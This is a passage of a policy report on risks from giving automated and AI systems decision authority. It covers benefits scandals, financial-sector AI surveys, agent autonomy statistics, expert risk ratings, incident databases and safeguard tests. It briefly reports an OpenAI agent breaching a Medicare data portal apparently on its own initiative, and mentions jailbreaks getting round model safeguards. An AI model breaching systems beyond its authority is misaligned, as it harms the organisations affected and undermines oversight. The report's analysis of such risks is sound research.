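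The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier state review of automatic decisions, reported in January 2017 (Associated Press, 2017). A third figure, 92%, refers to appeals. The state auditor found that only 8% of them upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The agency concluded that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud, so none of these figures shows that the claimants had received the right benefits.

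The gap between 85% and 44% also does not measure how much human review helped. The agency may have referred different kinds of cases to investigators, and staff who made fraud findings used the same decision rules as the software. In a batch of cases with some staff involvement, averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

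The errors came to light through claimants' lawsuits, a state audit and pressure from US congressman Sander Levin. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. It refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). In January 2024, after nearly nine years of litigation, a court gave final approval to a separate $20 million settlement for more than 3,000 people, according to Bridge Michigan. The computer system that is to replace the old one cost more than the refunds and settlement combined, at $78 million according to a letter by the agency's director, Julia Dale (2023).

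Few individuals faced consequences. The state moved the head of the agency to "special projects" in 2017. The Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could seek damages from the state for such violations of their rights. The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled for two agency supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023) because the four remaining claimants had not shown a breach of clearly established law.

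### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office's treatment of parents who claimed childcare benefit was the least automated of the three cases and probably did the most harm to individual families. Between 2004 and 2019 the office stopped parents' benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). From 2012 it regarded parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own contribution, and it gave no reasons when it stopped the money, NL Times (2020) reported from the first parliamentary inquiry.

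Software mainly determined whom officials examined. The tax office used a statistical model to score applications for risk, and the Dutch data protection authority later found that the office had unlawfully used applicants' nationality in the scoring. Officials separately treated dual nationality as suspicious, and the tax office admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny. A high score sent an application to a person for review but did not itself stop a payment or create a debt.

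No official was willing to reduce the parents' repayment demands to a reasonable size. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the state pays €9,000, and a mother must pay the other €1,000. If she can prove only €800 of her share, a proportionate demand would be small, but the tax office could reclaim the full €9,000. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, until 2019.

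Enforcement then increased the debts. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. When they fell behind, their penalties rose from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. The same article reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, while the outlet's earlier article puts the number at over 1,600. Neither count measures how many of these children would have stayed at home without the false accusations.

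Parents and their lawyers, the national ombudsman, journalists and a few persistent members of parliament brought the scandal to light. The first inquiry reported in December 2020 that the state had done parents "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), blamed the government, parliament and the courts. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024), the inquiry found that agencies such as the tax office had acted unlawfully and that judges had offered no protection.

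Tens of thousands of parents were victims, but the state has had great difficulty establishing which ones. In June, NL Times (2026) relayed a report by the newspaper NRC that about 20,000 parents had received compensation they weren't entitled to. At €30,000 each, the standard payments alone would total around €600 million. The ministry did not explicitly deny this. It explained that officials had believed parents who said they had received no letter, because they assumed the tax office's records of its own letters were incomplete. The ministry could not say how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

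### How errors turned into institutional damage

Every benefits office makes mistakes, and most mistakes harm only one claimant. In each case compared in the table, the same mistake reached thousands of people and continued for years.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Calculated debts | Found fraud, set penalties and started collection | Selected applications for officials to examine |
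| Missing human check | An official who obtains payroll records | An examiner who asks about intent | An official who can reduce an excessive demand |
| People affected | About 433,000 | 49,910 in the final review, not all wrongly accused | Tens of thousands |
| End of the practice | November 2019 | August 2015 | 2019 |
| Known cost | More than A$2.4 billion, including cancelled debts | About $41 million in refunds and settlement | €30,000 for each parent as a standard payment |
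| Political or legal result | Royal commission and class actions | New law and the right to sue the state | Resignation of the government |

The failure affected so many people because every case passed through the same rule, and no other official was deciding similar cases differently.

All three agencies also made people prove that they owed nothing. If an office sends 10,000 letters to people who owe nothing, and 3,000 don't answer because they have moved, are ill or miss the deadline, the office creates 3,000 false debts even if staff judge every reply perfectly. Better software or more careful examiners wouldn't reduce that number, because nobody examines those cases. A rule that silence leaves the case undecided would reduce it.

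Appeals could have corrected these errors, but few people used them. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from the period, while nobody appealed in 62,784, so about 7% of these cases were appealed. The notices often arrived late or at the wrong address, and did not explain why the agency thought a claimant had acted intentionally. By April 2015 more than 26,000 appeals of all kinds were waiting for a judge, according to FOX 17 (2016). Even a prompt appeal might not help. Grant Bauserman protested in time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency still took his tax refund, then declared its finding void three months later.

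The final review showed that 70% of the findings nobody had appealed were also unsound, so the high success rate in appeals didn't arise just because people with strong cases were the ones who appealed. An official could reasonably have suspected that it did, but checking a few hundred unappealed findings at random would have revealed the problem in the first few months.

Software explains least about why officials persisted. When someone pays a false debt to be rid of it, the payment appears in the accounts as money recovered, so a scheme that frightens people into paying can look successful. But Robodebt's managers also had the criticism and the tribunal decisions available to them for almost three years. They meant to save money rather than to hurt people, so this was not misuse in Anderljung and Hazell's sense. By the later years it was closer to what Critch and Russell call wilful indifference.

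Whether these cases count as stability harm depends on the institution. The benefits offices kept paying most claimants on time, but the institutions meant to correct errors did much worse. Michigan's appeals system was overloaded, Australian tribunals ruled correctly but did not change what the department did, and the Dutch state could not rely on its own letters when it tried to make amends. The fall of the Dutch government is a poor example of instability, even though it was the most dramatic event in these cases. Parliament investigated, ministers took responsibility, and an election followed on schedule, which is roughly how a stable democracy should deal with a scandal.

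### Effects on trust in government

According to the people closest to them, such cases damage trust in government. *Accountability and justice* states that Robodebt undermined people's willingness to trust and deal with government services. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired the second Dutch inquiry, warned in a speech to parliament that the feeling of having been outside the protection of the law cannot be repaired. This testimony gives a credible account of what victims went through, but it does not measure how trust changed in the population.

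Robodebt's effect on trust in government would be difficult to measure even with good surveys. Its 433,000 targets were less than 2% of Australia's population. If all of them had trusted the government before and none did afterwards, the national figure would fall by less than two percentage points, while a typical survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three. A survey could therefore find no change even if the victims had lost trust. A large fall would also be hard to attribute to Robodebt, because a pandemic and several unrelated scandals happened in the same years.

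Election results show no clear loss of trust. The Australian coalition that ran Robodebt won the 2019 election while the scheme was operating, and lost in 2022 after a campaign that covered many other issues. Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte's party won the most seats in March 2021, two months after his government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The scandals had little apparent effect on voting, but people can vote for a party and still be afraid of the tax office.

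The fear may matter more for stability than people's opinions of politicians. A better study would follow people who were billed for a false debt and similar people whose records happened to match, and compare how many in each group later claimed benefits they were entitled to. If fewer in the first group did, a benefits system could be failing people who no longer appeared in its statistics.

### Simple rules and modern AI

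A sceptic could object that these cases are not about AI. Robodebt's central error was to divide annual income evenly across fortnights, and the federal court in Michigan described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". People also chose the policies. The Michigan agency controlled the rules that MiDAS applied, and a clerk following the same rules by hand would have produced the same false debts.

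The objection is right about accuracy. A current language model that could read a claimant's payslips and her explanation would very probably notice that she had stopped work in December. It could also write her a letter that properly explained the suspicion, which the Michigan notices did not do. We can infer almost nothing from the 85% reversal rate about how often a modern system would be wrong.

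But the damage also depended on how much authority the agencies gave the result, and a better model is likely to be given more. If it makes 5 million decisions and only 1% are wrong, it harms 50,000 people, about as many as the Michigan review covered. How they fare still depends on what happens if they don't reply, whether an appeal stops the collection, and whether anyone checks a sample of uncontested decisions.

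A modern system's errors may also be harder to find. Robodebt's victims could work out what had gone wrong from two numbers on a letter, and it still took until 2019 to stop the scheme. A claimant whom a language model has judged unreliable may have no such calculation to point to. Against this, an agency can test a model on thousands of old cases before it uses it, and neither Robodebt nor MiDAS would have survived an honest test of that kind. The Dutch case is a warning against one popular remedy, because people made the final decisions there. (Experiments on officials who review algorithms give a better idea of when their involvement helps.)

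Michigan could take the decisions back because it still had trained staff in 2015, who reviewed more than 62,000 cases in about two years. This would have been much harder for an office that had let its caseworkers go, like the hypothetical office in its sixth year of automation.

### What governments let AI decide now

Some governments now require a person to make adverse decisions. Michigan has banned fraud findings that rest solely on discrepancies identified by a computer, although such a law leaves open how much an official must do before the finding counts as her own. The US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, announced a pilot in six states from January 2026 in which companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments. Under the announced rules, the software can support an approval, but a clinician must make any decision to refuse. The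 clinicians' independence is important because the companies earn a share of the money that refusals save.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system that had started as an assistant on the government's website, as a virtual minister. He said it would take over decisions on public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, and that this would make the tenders free of corruption. Diella would then have authority over large amounts of public money.

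By November 2026 the government was describing a much more modest role for Diella. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of a new purchasing system, Rama announced that Albania was ready to start building the system and that Diella was "being prepared" to help at every stage. He stressed that humans would still make the decisions. The account mentions no tender that Diella has decided, and Diella could not have decided any through the new system because it had not yet been built.

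The timetable has been vague. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed to bring AI into public purchasing by the autumn of the following year, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. In October 2026, she promised that its use would begin that autumn, according to the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026). A month later, Rama was still talking about starting construction.

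Even without the final decision, Diella would have considerable influence under Rama's plan. It would assemble a virtual file on every company from more than 40 public registers and oversee the technical specifications, price limits and evaluation of bids. The official who then receives the tender may have little left to decide. Because every tender would rely on the same file, a mistake in the tax register showing that a builder owes money could count against her across the country. Much like a Robodebt recipient, she would have to prove that a debt doesn't exist.

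Rama argued that critics judge public purchasing by its rare scandals, as if one failed operation cancelled out the 60,000 successful ones surgeons perform each year. Some figures support him. Contracts awarded without open competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year, before Diella had any role in awarding them. But surgeons mostly make their mistakes separately, whereas an error in a single system that checks every bid would recur across many of them.

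## Surveys and incident reports on the authority AI agents hold now

British financial firms say they use AI widely but give AI agents little authority. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, published their fourth survey on the subject, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, reports that 86% of firms now use AI, up from 75% in the 2024 survey and 58% in 2022.

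*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays the Financial Times's account of the results, in which 80% of firms have deployed AI agents, 2% give them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than a tenth expect agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. In Resultsense's summary, the 80% is instead the share of agents that only make recommendations. The difference between counting firms and counting agents matters because about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, so 2% of firms is about two firms, either of which could be running thousands of agents.

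Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* reports that 55% of AI uses in the 2024 survey involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% (about 13% of all uses) were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made many decisions alone but passed critical or unclear ones to a person. Only 2% of uses were fully autonomous, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). This figure and the earlier 2% measure different things, so the match doesn't show that nothing changed in two years.

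The share of AI uses that are fully autonomous can also understate AI's authority, because it counts every use equally. Suppose a bank has 50 uses of AI, and 49 of them draft letters or summarise documents. The other approves or blocks ten million card payments a day without human review. Only 2% of the bank's uses are fully autonomous, but that one use makes nearly all the decisions that affect customers.

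Other surveys give a very different impression. According to CIO Dive, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms, or about 58% of the total, gave the agents autonomy. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global survey in which over half of firms were experimenting with agents but only about 21% had gone beyond a pilot.

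These results may be compatible, because "autonomy" has many meanings. An agent that sorts incoming emails without asking is autonomous in one sense, but few regulators would worry about it. A common scale would help, and *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI for the FCA, devotes a chapter to a spectrum of AI autonomy. Until surveys use such a scale, the British figures are more useful for judging authority because they separate high autonomy from lower levels.

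### What firms don't know about their own systems

Firms may not know how much authority their systems have. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that British financial firms consider most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of firms surveyed said they understood suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网. A bank might buy fraud-detection software and report that it only flags suspicious payments, without realising that an update now lets it block them.

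Firms that share a supplier can also fail together. Three companies account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in 2026. In the 2024 survey, the top three cloud providers had 73%, while the top three model providers had 44%. If these figures are a fair guide, two banks are more likely to share a cloud provider than a model.

A survey that asks firms one at a time cannot measure the combined authority of their agents. Each firm could truthfully answer that its agents have modest permissions, even if all the agents would respond to the same news at the same time. The 25,000 savings agents in the hypothetical mass withdrawal might not appear in such a survey, because they work for the bank's customers. Banks have already reported outside agents trying to act in retail accounts.

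### How long agents work and how often people intervene

AI developers can observe some of what firms can only estimate. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic analysed the use of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, and measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. These stretches typically lasted about 45 seconds, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

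The increase was fairly steady and did not jump when Anthropic released a better model. This suggests that users were giving the agent more authority, not just getting a more capable one, though they may also have been giving it longer tasks.

New users let the agent take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. On the bank's four levels of authority, they had moved from approving actions beforehand to watching and correcting them. That may be sensible for code, which a programmer can usually restore to an earlier version, but it would be riskier for payments. The comparison doesn't prove that experience changed anyone's habits, because people who dislike supervising an agent may be more likely to keep using it.

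Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. Nearly half of their activity was software engineering, and finance was a small part. About 73% of actions seemed to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. These figures are reassuring about a typical action but less so about the total, since at that rate a million actions would include about 8,000 irreversible ones. Some of these would be harmless, such as sending a routine email.

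These estimates come from one developer, Anthropic, which used its own model to classify the actions. Anthropic cannot see every check that its customers carry out elsewhere. Its records could look the same whether or not a bank has an employee approve each payment in a separate program.

### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on how much harm they expected from AI by 2030. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025.

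The experts considered 24 kinds of risk from Slattery and colleagues' repository but rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each of these risks, they divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). If an expert gave 60 points to level 3, 25 to level 4 and 15 to level 5, her average severity would be 3.55 and her estimated chance of catastrophe would be 15%. "Catastrophic" meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy.

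Experts made each estimate twice, once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective measures. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity. The last column uses this report's distinctions and is not part of the study.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance with practical measures | Kind of harm |
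|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | Misuse or accident |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Mainly structural |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | Misuse |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | Harm to institutions, with or without intent |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | Unintended, to users and others |

The order within the table means very little, since only 0.05 points separate the top from the bottom. The chances of catastrophe are also too uncertain to rank misuse clearly above harm to institutions, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and from 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization.

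Misuse came first when all the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared in 26.8% of their choices, power centralization in 23.5%, and large-scale disinformation and surveillance in 22.1%. So experts worry a great deal about damage to institutions, but mainly from concentrated power and deliberate manipulation.

The category closest to the mass withdrawal is "multi-agent risks", which covers collusion and cascading failures among AI systems. It did not reach the top five on either measure, though one expert feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents that nobody fully understood or could simply turn off.

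The choice of categories may partly explain this low ranking. Harm from delegated authority is split among four categories (multi-agent risks, overreliance, loss of human agency and unreliable systems), while a single category covers everything from one person's malware to a state's autonomous weapons. An expert who feared that AI would disrupt the benefits system could have chosen any of the four, so votes for that concern would have been split among them.

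Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the severity scale also makes sudden events easier to imagine than slow ones. An expert can picture a power cut across several countries more readily than an appeals system that gets slightly worse every year. Overreliance ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth in severity, which might reflect this difficulty. Only people who had studied overreliance rated its severity, so the lower ranking might also mean that they were less alarmed by it.

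Some experts seem to have misread the scale. In written comments on both cyberattacks and scams, they described losses of $20 billion a year as catastrophic, although the threshold was $100 billion. This mistake would inflate the estimates for misuse, where annual losses are already large. It isn't clear how many experts made it.

All the probabilities are best treated as opinion, because the participants specialise in AI risk and some of them volunteered. Such specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a proven record in forecasting. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, although one of them set the bar at 800 million deaths rather than one million. The study's figures also can't be combined, since, as Saeri and colleagues warn, the same event could count under several risks. Experts gave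 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and treating those risks as independent would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 85% or more.

The answers on vulnerability are probably more reliable, because the experts agreed more closely on them. They rated information, national security and finance as the most vulnerable sectors. They considered AI users and affected members of the public highly vulnerable, but assigned most responsibility to governments and developers of general-purpose AI. They ranked cloud and data providers among the least vulnerable and assigned them comparatively little responsibility, even though a fault at one provider could stop many banks at once.

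Other surveys of people's fears are not about AI agents. The Federal Reserve, for example, regularly asks its market contacts which shocks worry them most. In the results it published in November 2025, the AI risk they raised came from investment in AI companies: investors would lose enthusiasm for AI and asset prices would fall.

### What incident databases count

Incident reports record harm that has already happened, or nearly happened. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents from two public databases. For each incident, two researchers recorded up to two harms, who suffered them, and what had gone wrong. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system.

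The incidents included 106 political and economic harms, all but one of which harmed society. If each came from a different incident, these two types of harm affected society in 21% of incidents. The full share is probably higher, because false information and cultural harms can also affect society.

However, very few of these cases resemble harm to social stability from giving AI systems authority to make decisions. Of the 106 political and economic harms, 95 were political manipulation or interference, often with faked pictures or recordings of politicians. Only four were losses of trust in institutions, and four were political instability. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, or 40%. The study therefore provides good evidence that misuse of generative AI can harm society, but little evidence about what happens when AI systems make decisions.

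Li and colleagues found 26 cases in which AI-generated material overwhelmed a service meant for people. Several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that they closed their online submission pages. One such story does little damage because an editor can reject it in a few minutes, but thousands can stop a magazine from accepting work from anyone, including writers who have never used AI. The AI systems needed no authority over the magazines to cause this, because they made stories easy to produce in large numbers.

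The results also depend on which systems researchers include. An earlier study by Velázquez and co-authors covered 639 incidents across all kinds of AI and found that most harmed the system's user and involved no malice. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. It may also arise because the earlier study used language models to classify its incidents, while Li's team classified theirs by hand.

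Both databases define an incident as a single event, and one requires the event to be sudden. This leaves out slow harms such as the higher margins at German petrol stations. The definitions also don't account for scale, so a scheme like Robodebt, which raised false debts against about 433,000 people, could count as one incident, the same as one fake video of a celebrity.

News coverage also biases the data, because journalists are more likely to hear about a deepfake than about a fault a company found in its own tests. People who secretly use AI at work have good reason to keep quiet about it. When a report didn't establish whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. Their percentages therefore describe what people report, and we cannot use them to estimate how often AI causes each kind of harm.

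### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

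The breach is best classified as direct harm, because the agent's own action affected an identifiable organisation. If the breach exposed anyone's records, it directly harmed them too. As with the hack of Hugging Face, it would be misuse only if a person had told the agent to break in, and the reported facts do not suggest that anyone did.

On these facts, the Medicare breach was not stability harm, because its effects were minor and did not stop Medicare from paying for health care, which is its function. Some would argue that a public insurer must also keep its records secure, and that the breach damaged this function. That argument would be strong if patients had begun to withhold information from their doctors, but a single minor breach is weak evidence that they had.

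A similar breach, with the same intent, could harm the stability of society. Suppose an agent altered the bank details in a million records, and Medicare had to suspend payments for a month while staff checked them. Clinics that depend on those payments might be unable to pay their nurses, and patients would lose appointments. The harm would depend more on what the agent could change, and whether staff could restore it, than on why it broke in.

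The delay of about three months is worrying even though the effects were minor, because during that time the government could not investigate the breach, warn anyone affected or look for the same weakness in other portals. People and organisations failed to share information, and a more obedient agent would not have corrected that. The delay also shows how much the public record depends on disclosure by developers. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. A count of public incidents in August would have missed the Medicare breach.

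## Tests of safeguards, from human review to trading halts

Most safeguards that AI developers have built so far are designed to stop people with bad intentions. A model refuses to write a phishing message, the developer bans the account that asked for one, and only vetted customers get the most dangerous capabilities. These safeguards separate bad requests or users from good ones, so they do nothing about a run caused by 25,000 authorised savings agents.

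Such safeguards do measurable good against misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes filters trained to check what goes into a model and what comes out. In a test with a large set of machine-written attacks, the filters cut the share that got dangerous information out of the model from 86% to 4.4%. Determined attackers still get through. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes ways round the safeguards of every system the institute had tested, though the time needed for one kind of attack rose from about 10 minutes to over 7 hours between two models released six months apart. Breeden pointed out in her June speech that attackers can also breach the safeguards on models that anyone can download.

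Restricting access can even make stability harm more likely. If a regulator allows only two vetted suppliers to sell savings agents, fraudsters will find it harder to get one, but every customer's agent will run on one of two models.

| Safeguard | Harm it mainly addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Misuse | Filters stop most test attacks but not the most determined |
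| Banning users, restricting access | Misuse | Little public evidence, and a banned user can download another model |
| Consent check for each payment | Misuse, some direct harm | Less fraud on European card payments |
| Human review | Direct harm, and stability harm that starts with errors | Experiments conflict |
| Trading halt | Stability harm, whatever the trigger | Calmer trading in the US in 2020, faster selling in China in 2016 |
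| Limit on dependence on one model | Stability harm from common failure | Good in theory, but different models often make the same mistakes |
| Market-wide kill switch for AI | Stability harm, some misuse | Untested |

### Experiments on human review

The earlier calculation for a benefits office was based on reviewers catching 90% of errors. Experiments suggest that this rate is optimistic, although their results differ on where reviewers go wrong.

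In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias, the tendency to trust software even when other evidence contradicts it, and selective adherence, the tendency to follow a system's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants in their Dutch experiments made decisions about teachers with the help of a performance prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from human experts.

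In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow advice from the algorithm than advice from experts. The same was true of the 904 participants in the second, but they followed the advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. In the third, 1,345 civil servants showed neither a preference for the algorithm's advice nor this bias against minority teachers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then very recent, had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, officials may become less alert as the scandal recedes.

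The result on automation bias also offers only limited reassurance, because officials who defer to a mistaken algorithm as often as to a mistaken expert show no automation bias by this measure, yet the mistakes still take effect. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one built to be fair.

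Two studies suggest that doctors may accept bad advice from a language model and make little use of good advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI. They worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Those who received correct advice scored 84.9% on average, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 American doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. Both samples are small, and doctors may take more care with a real patient than with a written case.

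The work a rejection creates may affect human review as much as the reviewer's attitude does. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI system had extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. A caseworker who must write a new decision whenever she rejects an AI's draft has the same reason to approve it.

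Rare errors are also harder to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading benefit claims is a different task, but if the benefits office's reviewers also missed 30%, 30 of the day's 100 wrong decisions would reach claimants, three times as many as the office had planned for. A more accurate AI system makes errors rarer, which may lead reviewers to miss a larger share of them and offset part of the gain.

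Reviewers may lack the skill as well as the attention to catch errors. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is what a reviewer has to do.

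### Whether review protects claimants or the agency

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that they assume people can do so effectively. He concludes that if people can't, the requirement does harm, because it creates a false sense of security and makes a flawed system look acceptable. Suppose a council wants to buy a fraud-scoring system that critics consider too unreliable. A promise that "an official makes the final decision" may persuade the council to approve it. When the errors appear, the supplier can blame the official, who can in turn blame the score.

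Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its planned form of review works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could start. More recently, Green told the Financial Times that one practical reason review fails is that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, as quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

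The best counterexample comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Nobody had told them about the fault, but they had other information about the family and used it.

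Interface design can help too. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested interfaces that make people stop and think, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing them the system's. The 199 participants relied less on wrong advice with these interfaces than with ordinary explanations. But they liked the most effective designs least, so an office that chooses software by asking its staff might pick a less effective design.

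Green's claim that people cannot do this job is therefore too strong, but his demand for evidence is right and easy to meet. An agency can slip 100 decisions with known errors into the reviewers' normal work before any of them takes effect. If reviewers catch 60, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%, so the agency cannot plan on 90%.

Even an excellent reviewer corrects only errors, and the savings agents made none. Their case needs a safeguard that responds to the total.

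### How trading halts work

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading for everyone once prices have moved by a set amount. In the US, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 15-minute pauses don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A halt is meant to give sellers time to check whether the bad news is true and buyers time to arrive. A five-second pause helped end the steepest part of the 2010 crash.

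China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index fell 5%, and the fall reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January the same sequence ended the trading day in under half an hour. The regulator withdrew the rule that evening.

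Its explanation was a "magnet effect", in which a threshold attracts prices towards it. For example, an investor might plan to sell next week. Once the market is down 5% and about to reopen, she knows that a further 2% fall will lock her in, so she sells at once, as do thousands of others. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024) derive a similar effect in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't adjust their holdings while the market is closed, so they sell before it closes. In the model, this makes prices more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it.

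China had other troubles that week, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Removing the circuit breaker didn't solve these problems, and the Shanghai market lost over 20% that month. The circuit breaker probably sped up the selling on those two days rather than causing it.

The American breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index did not fall as far as the second threshold on any of them. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that the pauses had calmed the market without causing harm, but nobody can know what would have happened without them, and on 16 March the index still finished 12% down. The obvious difference from China is the distance between thresholds. After the first pause, the American index could fall another 6 percentage points before the next pause and 13 before the market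 closed for the day, while the Chinese index could fall only 2 before reaching its next threshold.

Pauses on withdrawals have a similarly mixed record. In March 1933, President Roosevelt closed every American bank for about a week. Silber (2009) recounts in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* that within two weeks of the reopening, people had brought back more than half of the cash they had hoarded. But the government had used the week to decide which banks could reopen, and had in effect promised to back them. People returned their cash because of this rescue, which the pause gave the government time to arrange.

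American money market funds hold short-term debt and let investors withdraw daily. Under a later rule with an announced threshold, a fund could block withdrawals if its easily sold assets fell below 30% of its total assets. Li, Li, Macchiavelli and Zhou (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, found that in March 2020 investors withdrew faster from funds approaching that threshold. The regulator abolished these blocks in 2023.

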